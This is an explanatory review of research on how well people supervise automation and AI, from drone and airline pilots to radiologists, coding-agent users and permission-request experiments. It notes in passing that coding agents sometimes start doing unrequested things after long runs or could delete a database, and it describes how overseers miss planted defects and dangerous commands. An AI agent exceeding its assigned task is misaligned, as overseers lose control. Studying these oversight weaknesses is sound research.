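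Drone operators also do very different jobs. On the Pioneer, one operator stood outside and steered the aircraft through take-off and landing with controls like those of a model aircraft, while another sat indoors and mostly monitored the autopilot. Williams (2007) points out in *Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements* that the Global Hawk could continue a normal flight even with no pilot present. Flying experience might be valuable for steering the Pioneer by hand and nearly useless in the other jobs.

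### Flying a drone by hand

Williams, who reviewed the research for the FAA, describes two experiments in which people with different backgrounds flew a simulated drone by hand. In one, Fogel and colleagues (1973) compared Navy attack pilots, people who flew radio-controlled aircraft as a hobby, and people with no experience of either. The Navy pilots did best. The other two groups improved considerably with practice, and Fogel's team suggested that a short course could bring many untrained people who met some minimum standards up to the required level.

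They also compared two kinds of joystick. One moved the drone's control surfaces directly. With the other, the operator chose how far the drone should bank or pitch, and the control system adjusted the surfaces to match. Everybody flew better with the second joystick, whatever their experience.

Schreiber and colleagues (2002) tested seven groups on learning to fly the Predator. People who had never flown did significantly worse than everyone else, and people who had already flown the Predator did significantly better. In between, groups with different amounts and kinds of experience in other aircraft performed at about the same level. Aviation Today reports, probably from the same study, that 150 to 200 hours of flying was enough for most pilots to learn the Predator's basic manoeuvres and landings.

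Some flying experience helped, but further experience in other aircraft seemed to add little. Experience with the Predator itself helped more than any of this. But it combined practice at the task with knowledge of the system, so the result does not show which was responsible.

Experience can even do some harm at first. Pilots in an aircraft feel acceleration and see movement at the edge of their vision, and they use both when landing. Drone operators get neither, and Aviation Today cites evidence that experienced pilots may have to unlearn their dependence on these cues.

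Both experiments tested how well people could steer. Schreiber and colleagues did not test how well participants managed airspace or communicated, and neither experiment required anyone to decide whether a working autopilot was doing the right thing.

### Gamers and pilots as supervisors

*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017), a University of Liverpool study, came closer to testing supervision. Sixty people supervised a simulated cargo drone on a short flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. They were split equally among professional pilots, private pilots, video game players, and people who neither flew nor played.

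The participants watched a 33-minute recording that showed the view ahead, a map, the flight instruments and messages about the drone's automatic system's decisions. The recording stopped at 21 points, three in each phase of the flight. At each stop, participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three actions, which always included leaving the automatic system in charge and taking manual control. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Two experienced drone pilots had agreed on the best answer for each decision.

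| Group | Best answers, out of 21 | Average confidence per decision, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 8.6 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Video game players | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| Neither | 13.5 | 7.0 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that people without pilot training could do the job, and that gamers in particular might be useful recruits. But the averages rise in the order one would expect if flying helped. Professional pilots averaged 2.2 more correct decisions than people with neither background, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. With fifteen people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

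The case for gamers rests partly on the most dangerous decisions, where their confidence matched their accuracy better than the other groups' did, but this pattern was not statistically significant either. Wheatcroft told Smithsonian magazine in *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?* that there was not yet enough research to be sure. The same article quotes a drone instructor who found gamers good at handling small drones and cameras, but thought pilots did better with larger drones because they understood the other aspects of flying.

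Wheatcroft and colleagues also report that all the groups were much more confident when they left the automatic system in charge than when they took over. This difference appears to come from a mistake in the analysis. They compared total confidence scores, but judging by their size, the totals for automatic control each cover five decisions and those for manual control only two. Dividing by the number of decisions gives an average of 7.8 for automatic control and 8.6 for manual control in the least dangerous situations, and about 7.5 for both in the most dangerous. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people prefer to trust the machine.

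The recording stopped at every event, so participants did not have to notice that something was wrong. They also chose responses from a list, so they did not have to think of one themselves. Manual practice helped Kessel and Wickens's students notice trouble, but this experiment could not have detected the same benefit in pilots.

### The Air Force trains people who have never flown

A shortage of pilots eventually forced the Air Force to try recruits without flying experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (2010) describes a trial course for officers from fields such as communications, security and medicine. They began with about 18 hours in small aircraft, then trained in simulators and took classes in sensors, weapons and mission planning.

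After two classes, the Air Force increased the time in real aircraft from 18 hours to 37, to give students more practice tracking events in three dimensions. At that point all the students were passing, although some found the course difficult. The trial had only about ten students per class, and an Air Force official warned against reading much into the early results.

The same article shows that pilots also had something to learn, because knowing how to fly was only part of what the work required. The Air Force had been sending new graduates of its ordinary pilot school straight to drone training, and found that they lacked basic knowledge of combat planning. It created an extra course, which they took alongside the students who had never flown.

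A later comparison favoured people with more flying experience. According to Shephard Media's *Manned flight critical to RPA pilots, USAF finds* (2014), the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron compared students from the new drone course with graduates of traditional pilot training. The drone students needed more check rides, which are flights with an examiner. Major Jack Antedomenico, who presented the findings, called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation" for the job.

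He came from Creech Air Force Base, where crews learned to launch and recover the aircraft. If the check rides tested take-offs and landings, flying experience would help, and the finding would be weak evidence about how well people watch an autopilot for hours mid-flight. The traditional graduates had also had longer and more expensive training, so some of their advantage may have come from having more instruction, whether or not it involved flying.

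*Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, by Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), gives a small hint of what flying experience adds beyond steering. Eight two-person crews of drone students flew a simulated port patrol that included an emergency. Students who had flown real aircraft scored higher on teamwork, such as delegating tasks and asking questions. Flying experience was not significantly related to scores for solving problems, managing tasks or keeping track of where they were. With so few crews and so many correlations tested, the one positive result might be due to chance.

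### What airline pilots forget

Being able to do a task helps a supervisor only while the skill lasts. Bainbridge predicted that people who mostly monitor would lose the skills they need to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how far these skills had declined in sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours.

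The pilots flew a realistic simulator with different amounts of automation. Casner and colleagues found that their skills in scanning the instruments and handling the controls were slightly rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the pilots ever practised with the autopilot and steering guidance both switched off. This agrees with a 1971 experiment in which people who had learned these skills well still had them after four months without flying.

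One result suggests that partial automation can be harder than none. After abandoning a landing, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with steering guidance and the autothrottle controlled the thrust. When they also controlled the thrust and had no steering guidance, they did so on only 2 of 32. Casner and colleagues attributed this to the fast pace of that phase of flight. But they also saw pilots miss speeds and altitudes earlier in the flight, and thought the cause might be the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off. Asiana 214 crashed while its pilots were using a similar combination.

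The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management system, nearly all could tune the radio and reach the first beacon. They had difficulty later, when they had to keep track of their position and work out what to do next. Seven of the sixteen misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without any such error.

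Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally identify the fault.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
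| All the airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each problem, which fits the idea that experienced people know what normal looks like. But they did not always check the other instruments or keep the aircraft out of trouble. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning between four and thirteen times. Fourteen of the sixteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust.

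During the rest of the flight, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general or something else. They were thinking about something else about 20% of the time when the flight management system was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76).

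Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they let their minds wander. That is plausible, but the experiment measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day. Some pilots may be worse at concentrating, which would cause both without any skill having faded. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't prove that their skills had declined.

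A supervisor needs the mental skills more often than the manual ones, because monitoring and flying both involve keeping track of the plan and diagnosing faults. If the mental skills fade first, someone who could once do the task may still handle the controls smoothly but lose much of what made them a good supervisor.

### Hawley and the Patriot missile

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot air-defence system for the US Army, argues that automation requires more skilled people, although armies and companies often hope it will let them use less skilled ones. Patriot can track aircraft and missiles, classify them and fire at them largely by itself, while its crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the planes as missiles.

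In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that the Army had not recognised how much automation changed the crew's job. The machine handles the routine cases and leaves people the unusual and ambiguous ones, which are the hardest to judge. Crews had mainly learned set drills, which do not prepare anybody to decide in seconds whether the machine is wrong. A crew without the expertise to question the machine's recommendations will tend to accept them, which makes the system fully automatic in practice even though a person is formally in control. Hawley therefore wanted supervisors to have longer training and more experience than the operators of less automated weapons.

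His argument is based on his long familiarity with the system and on a few disasters, and it does not compare expert crews with inexperienced ones. Several other things went wrong in the shootings, including the identification of friendly aircraft, and an expert crew with the same few seconds to decide might also have fired.

Hawley's "expertise" also combines knowledge of air warfare with knowledge of the Patriot system. Someone who understood air warfare might have doubted that an enemy missile would appear in that place on that course, while someone who knew Patriot might have doubted the label because the system was prone to that mistake. Either doubt could have saved the aircraft, so the case shows that supervisors need expertise but not which kind they need most.

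### What having done the task gives a supervisor

People who have done a task know how it normally goes, and this is the benefit with the best experimental support. Kessel and Wickens's students learned in three days how the cursor normally responded, which made them better at noticing when it stopped responding as it should. The 747 pilots nearly always saw that an instrument was wrong even without a warning.

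Being able to do the task should also help a supervisor judge consequences, such as which errors are dangerous and how much time is left to correct them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Instructors and Air Force officers believe it from experience, but pilots in the Liverpool experiment did not make significantly better decisions than non-pilots in either dangerous or safe situations.

The ability to take over is valuable when a person can still do the job at the moment the machine fails. A Predator crew needed it for landings. A Patriot crew could not track and intercept a missile by hand, so it could do little more than refuse to fire.

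Being able to do the task doesn't enable a supervisor to predict what the machine will do next. A pilot may see at once that the aircraft is too fast and still not know that the autothrottle has stopped controlling its speed. Knowing this would have alerted the pilot before there was anything unusual to see.

The benefits of domain competence may also level off early. In Schreiber's experiment, people with some flying experience did better than people with none, but how much experience they had in other aircraft mattered little. This seems consistent with the pilot survey, in which pilots with more flight hours did not explain surprises better. If the benefits do level off, an organisation that needs supervisors should make sure they have done the task long enough to know what normal looks like, but should not expect ten more years of doing it to teach them about the machine.

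## Do people who know the AI oversee it better than people who know the subject?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found evidence that solving problems alone and solving them with an AI's help are separate abilities. In their study, 667 people solved reasoning problems, some alone and some with a chatbot. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, the problems covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and came from a set that researchers often use to test AI models.

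Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a person who happens to get hard questions does not look less able. In the simplest version, a person with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more point of ability raises that to 73%. Riedl and Weidmann's model also gives each person a second ability, *κ*, for questions answered with the AI. Separating the two abilities makes the model's predictions more accurate, which it would not do if a single ability explained both kinds of performance. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a later paper that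 reports these statistics, puts the gain at 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, about five times its standard error.

The people who benefited most from the AI on questions it could answer also tended to benefit most on questions it could not answer, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that people with a high *κ* were not simply copying the AI's answers more readily, because copying should have helped only on questions the AI could answer.

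Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and that Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, raised it by 23. Working alone, people got about 56% of the questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. So Llama helped people almost as much as GPT-4o did, even though it scored lower than the average participant. Weaker participants gained the most from the AI, but the strongest still had the best results with it.

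People with a stronger theory of mind (the ability to work out what somebody else knows and thinks) did better with the AI. This ability did not predict how well they did alone. Riedl told Northeastern University that some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old. How well the same person took the AI's perspective also changed from moment to moment, and the quality of its responses varied with it.

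Theory of mind may help people understand a particular AI system, because someone who asks what the AI does and doesn't know has begun to think about where it will fail. But it is distinct from both that understanding and knowledge of the subject. Participants could also get a question right by writing a good prompt, without having to notice that the AI was wrong, whereas an overseer often sees only finished work and has to find the mistake in it. Both models also date from 2024, and much better ones have since replaced them. When the AI can answer nearly every question alone, the person working with it has less to contribute beyond catching the occasional error.

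### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Experiments in medicine test this more directly, because researchers can deliberately give experts wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

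When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated only about 20%, 25% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The radiologists could not have protected themselves by understanding the system, because there was no real system and the researchers had chosen the errors.

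*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024), a larger study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, casts doubt on how much seniority matters overall. Neither years of experience, specialty, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI assistance changed a radiologist's performance. Inaccurate AI predictions made performance worse. These results do not necessarily contradict Dratsch and colleagues. Senior radiologists could be better at resisting wrong advice but gain less from correct advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

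Domain competence may matter mainly relative to the AI's ability. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at telling when to overrule it. If so, a radiologist could become a worse overseer without losing any skill if the hospital bought a better system. Most of the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of the overall pattern than of which tasks people still do better than AI.

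### How developers supervise coding agents

A radiologist with an AI tool usually judges one suggestion at a time, but someone overseeing an AI agent has more to do because the agent plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. In a Microsoft study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write code. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, sixteen used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at the researchers' company.

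The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, they limited what it could do, for example by listing commands it must never run or by writing standing instructions about the project. They then planned the work with the agent, agreeing on a design and dividing the work into small pieces they could test separately. While the agent worked, they could watch its logs and stop it, but they rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and they talked about reviewing more than the other three forms.

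In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, these developers did a lot of planning and instructing but little continuous monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made monitoring less necessary, because the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. A pilot can't wait until after the landing to check the automation, which may be the biggest practical difference between supervising an autopilot and overseeing a coding agent. That difference disappears if the agent does serious damage, such as deleting a database, before the developer checks its work.

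Understanding the specific system helped the developers mostly in planning. One said they had a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time, which helped them decide how much guidance to give. Another had noticed that the agent started doing things nobody had asked for after half an hour to an hour of continuous work. Years of programming without agents would not have taught them where a particular agent fails. This knowledge is still much vaguer than a rule about when an autothrottle stops controlling speed.

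Reviewing the code required domain competence, and the developers often looked for ways to review less. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts. Developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. In areas they did not know, they trusted the agent.

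Relying on tests makes sense if they cover everything that matters, but somebody has to know what they should cover, which requires nearly as much understanding of the task as reading the code does. One developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code at all, and some developers had the agent write the tests too.

The last shortcut means that people check least where they are least able to notice an error. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language new to the developer within the past month. The developer reported reviewing every line and said "they looked legit". Someone who knew both Go and the agent well might have agreed or might have found a problem. We can't tell which from the interviews, because nobody checked how many errors the developers had missed.

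### Code that passes the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) counted missed errors in an experiment with 36 people, and found that programming skill helped people catch errors while experience with AI agents apparently did not. Each person completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

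In one task, participants asked the agent for a program to keep a running total of a customer's charges. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a person could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero. To think of that test, the person had to consider what could go wrong with refunds.

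Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. Those who rated their own Python skill higher succeeded more often.

| Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The exact rates are uncertain because each person had two silent defects to fix, so these percentages amount to about two fixes by the beginners and eight by the advanced programmers. The overall trend was statistically significant, with a correlation of 0.34. People who had used AI agents more were no better at fixing defects.

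The experiment did not compare the two kinds of knowledge fairly, although its result appears to favor domain competence. It measured experience by how much participants said they had used agents of any kind, not by what they understood about them. A thousand hours with the same flight management system did surprisingly little to improve pilots' understanding of it. The researchers had also planted the defects, so knowing how some other coding agent tends to fail would not have helped participants work out where to look. The experiment shows that general familiarity with agents is not enough, but it could not show how much a good understanding of this agent would have helped.

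In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 of these, they made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five cases the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Most failures therefore came before the evidence appeared, when people had to think of what to test.

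Participants were usually confident even when they failed to fix the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants succeeded and 5.8 minutes where they failed, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

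One result suggests that learning about the particular agent may help. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised the defect more often. Some may have learned a little about this agent, namely that its code could pass the checks and still be wrong. The improvement could also have come from practice with the tasks or from a suspicion that the experiment contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

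That suspicion may fade after people watch the agent succeed once. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Data from ordinary use also suggest that people who know the subject oversee the AI better, although the subject is often not programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that session's task from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python could be rated an expert for telling the agent exactly which accounting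 rules a script had to enforce and catching a case it handled wrongly.

Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, and everyone else 5–7%. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level. Similarly, some flying experience helped people learn to operate a drone, but more of it added little.

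The comparisons accounted for the type and estimated value of the work, but the measure of expertise has a more serious problem. The model rated users partly on what they asked the agent to verify and on whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Catching errors therefore tends to raise a user's expertise rating, and it also makes success more likely. Some of the relationship between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic defined expertise, rather than from what users knew before the session.

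Verified success is also a weak measure of hidden errors. A session qualifies if the model judges that the user achieved the goal and there is some hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed its checks, so a similar session in Anthropic's data could have counted as a verified success. Anthropic's data are better evidence that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent than that it helps them catch the agent's mistakes.

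### What experienced users approve and interrupt

Experienced users of an agent supervise it differently from new users. Claude Code users can approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this choice changes with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

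These users may have learned when the agent needs watching, so they stop approving every action and intervene when something looks wrong. If so, they have the judgement that airline training managers described as knowing when to click the automation off. But there are simpler possible explanations. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but those who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad experiences with the agent probably never reached 750 sessions. The Decoder interprets the same study as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Neither interpretation establishes whether they interrupted at the right moments.

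The permission requests may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself mean users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. People may find a plan easier to judge than one command among hundreds, or think it more worth their time.

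Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment and secretly replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

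The drop from 17% to 5% seems to be a failure of attention, since the testers could hardly have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Bainbridge expected this kind of failure in people who watch a machine that nearly always works correctly. Knowing about programming or the agent doesn't help overseers who have stopped reading.

### Explaining how a writing assistant works

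The studies of coding agents measured experience with AI, which is a poor substitute for understanding it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) instead taught people how one system worked, which may have made them worse at overseeing it. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to use one to write a cover letter for a job. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how it generated and filtered its suggestions and how the user's text influenced them. On a short test, the second group showed a better understanding of the mechanism.

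The assistant used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and suggested up to five continuations at a time. The researchers had it add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. They expected people who understood the system to catch more of these mistakes because earlier research had found, for instance, that drivers who understand how adaptive cruise control works are better at overriding it when it is unsafe.

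Instead, that group's finished letters contained more errors per word, counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was statistically significant and moderate in size, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word they wrote. They rated the assistant somewhat easier to use, and Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made them trust it too much. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, clarity and tone.

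This result is tentative for several reasons. It was reversed in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the system worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% of those accepted by the others. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. Native speakers did not accept significantly fewer faulty suggestions, but with 48 people the study could easily have missed such an effect.

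The longer video also taught people how a language model continues a sentence, which was the wrong thing for this task. It did not explain that two in five suggestions would contain a mistake. Someone can know how a language model produces text without knowing which sentence to check. A video of typical faulty suggestions might have had the opposite effect, but Rismani and colleagues did not try one.

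### Does general knowledge of AI make people more careful?

Many organisations respond to the risks of AI by teaching their staff AI literacy, a general knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately, although AI literacy would be expected to improve calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

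People who know more about AI may expect more from it, or may find it harder to separate the AI's contribution from their own. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with high AI literacy may have differed from the others in other ways. The participants also judged their total scores, and someone who overestimates that total could still be good at spotting the individual answers that need checking.

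A trial with doctors shows that training in AI doesn't prevent automation bias, even in people who also know the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That half scored about 73%, and the other half about 85%. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

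General lessons about AI may be too general to help people decide which outputs to check. A doctor who knows that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence has reason to doubt every recommendation, but no reason to doubt one more than another. Checking them all as thoroughly as if there were no AI would remove most of the benefit of using it. The doctor would need either enough medical knowledge to notice that a recommendation looks odd or enough knowledge of the model to expect an error in that kind of case.

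### What each study measured

None of these studies directly compares competence in the subject with tested understanding of a particular AI system. Most measured only one of the two, and the measures of AI knowledge were usually indirect.

| Study | Measure of domain competence | Measure of knowledge about the AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Weidmann | Score without AI | None; measured theory of mind instead | Ability with AI differed from ability alone |
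| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience as a radiologist | None | Senior radiologists resisted wrong advice better, but not well |
| Yu and colleagues | Experience and specialty | Familiarity with AI tools | None reliably predicted the effect of AI help |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Self-rated Python skill | Self-reported use of agents | Python skill went with fixing more defects; agent use did not |
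| Anthropic, on expertise | An AI model's rating of the user | None separately | Users rated above novice succeeded more often |
| Anthropic, on autonomy | None | Number of sessions | Experienced users approved more automatically and interrupted more |
| Rismani and colleagues | Native language, as a check | Instruction about the mechanism, with a test | People who learned the mechanism left more errors |
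| Fernandes and colleagues | None | General AI literacy | People with higher literacy judged their scores less accurately |

Domain competence is more strongly linked to good oversight than knowledge of the AI is, but partly because it is easier to measure. Years in radiology and skill in Python measure it imperfectly, while familiarity with AI tools, hours of use and general AI literacy may not measure knowledge of the AI being supervised at all. Only Rismani and colleagues both taught people about a specific system and tested what they had learned, and their lesson left out the system's weaknesses.

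A fair experiment would need an agent with real weaknesses that are regular enough to learn, and overseers who differ in how well they can do its task. At each skill level, researchers would teach half of the overseers where the agent tends to fail, and give the other half equally long instruction about the task itself. They would then count how many errors each group caught, including kinds of errors the training had not mentioned, and how often each group rejected correct work. If overseers mostly lack an understanding of the specific system, a mediocre programmer who had studied the agent should catch about as many errors as a better one who had not.

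## Can an overseer predict what an AI system will do?

An autopilot follows fixed rules that a patient person can write down, although pilots often fail to learn them. Nobody has a similar list of rules for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and AI agents. It produces text piece by piece, calculating how likely each possible next piece is and usually choosing partly at random among the likely ones. The calculation depends on billions of numbers set during training, which developers cannot turn into rules that a person could learn. An overseer may therefore need an understanding of the system that nobody can provide.

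### What a language model responds to

Unlike an autopilot, which responds to a limited set of settings and measurements, a language model responds to all the text it receives, including details that should make no difference. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and recent models on everyday reasoning about causes. Small changes in wording or context often made both fail. The most accurate model whose weights anyone can download, gemma-4-31b, did about as well as the human participants.

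People and models also tended to make similar mistakes. This helps an overseer somewhat, because the model's answer may need checking when a question would confuse a person. But the resemblance was only moderate for individual questions, and it may not extend to specialised work such as programming.

AI agents are harder to predict than chatbots because each step affects the next. If an agent makes fifty independent choices in a task, and each has a 98% chance of going the usual way, the whole task goes the usual way only 36% of the time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

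*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that testers can manage without a complete list of a system's possible behaviours if their range has limits, because a sample can then represent the rest. This condition holds less well for agents, which choose their own sources of information and act on what they find. An overseer who learns by watching must also infer how an agent will behave from a sample of what it has done. According to disclosures cited in the paper, even developers' own staff failed to foresee what their agents would do in tests in 2026.

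An analyst cannot draw a state diagram of a language model, but could draw one for much of the software around it, including the settings that determine which model answers and which actions need a person's approval.

### Generalising from one answer to the next

When people have no rules to learn, they predict a model's performance from what they have seen it do. Someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such expectations in an online survey. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972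 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, but the changes that did occur followed a fairly regular pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people were more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

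To test whether people's expectations matched what models could do, the researchers scored each prediction as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and *α* sets how heavily the model's wrong answers count. With *α* = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits somebody willing to use the model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. With *α* = 99, the score suits somebody who wants to be 99% sure the model is right before using it. The researchers then scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

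At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. Giving every question a 50% chance would score 0.5, so people's expectations were not much better than that. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. This is plausible, but the change in ranking could be due to chance, because all eight scores at this threshold were within 0.013 of one another and were calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The scores are stronger evidence that people predict all these models poorly than that they predict the best ones worst.

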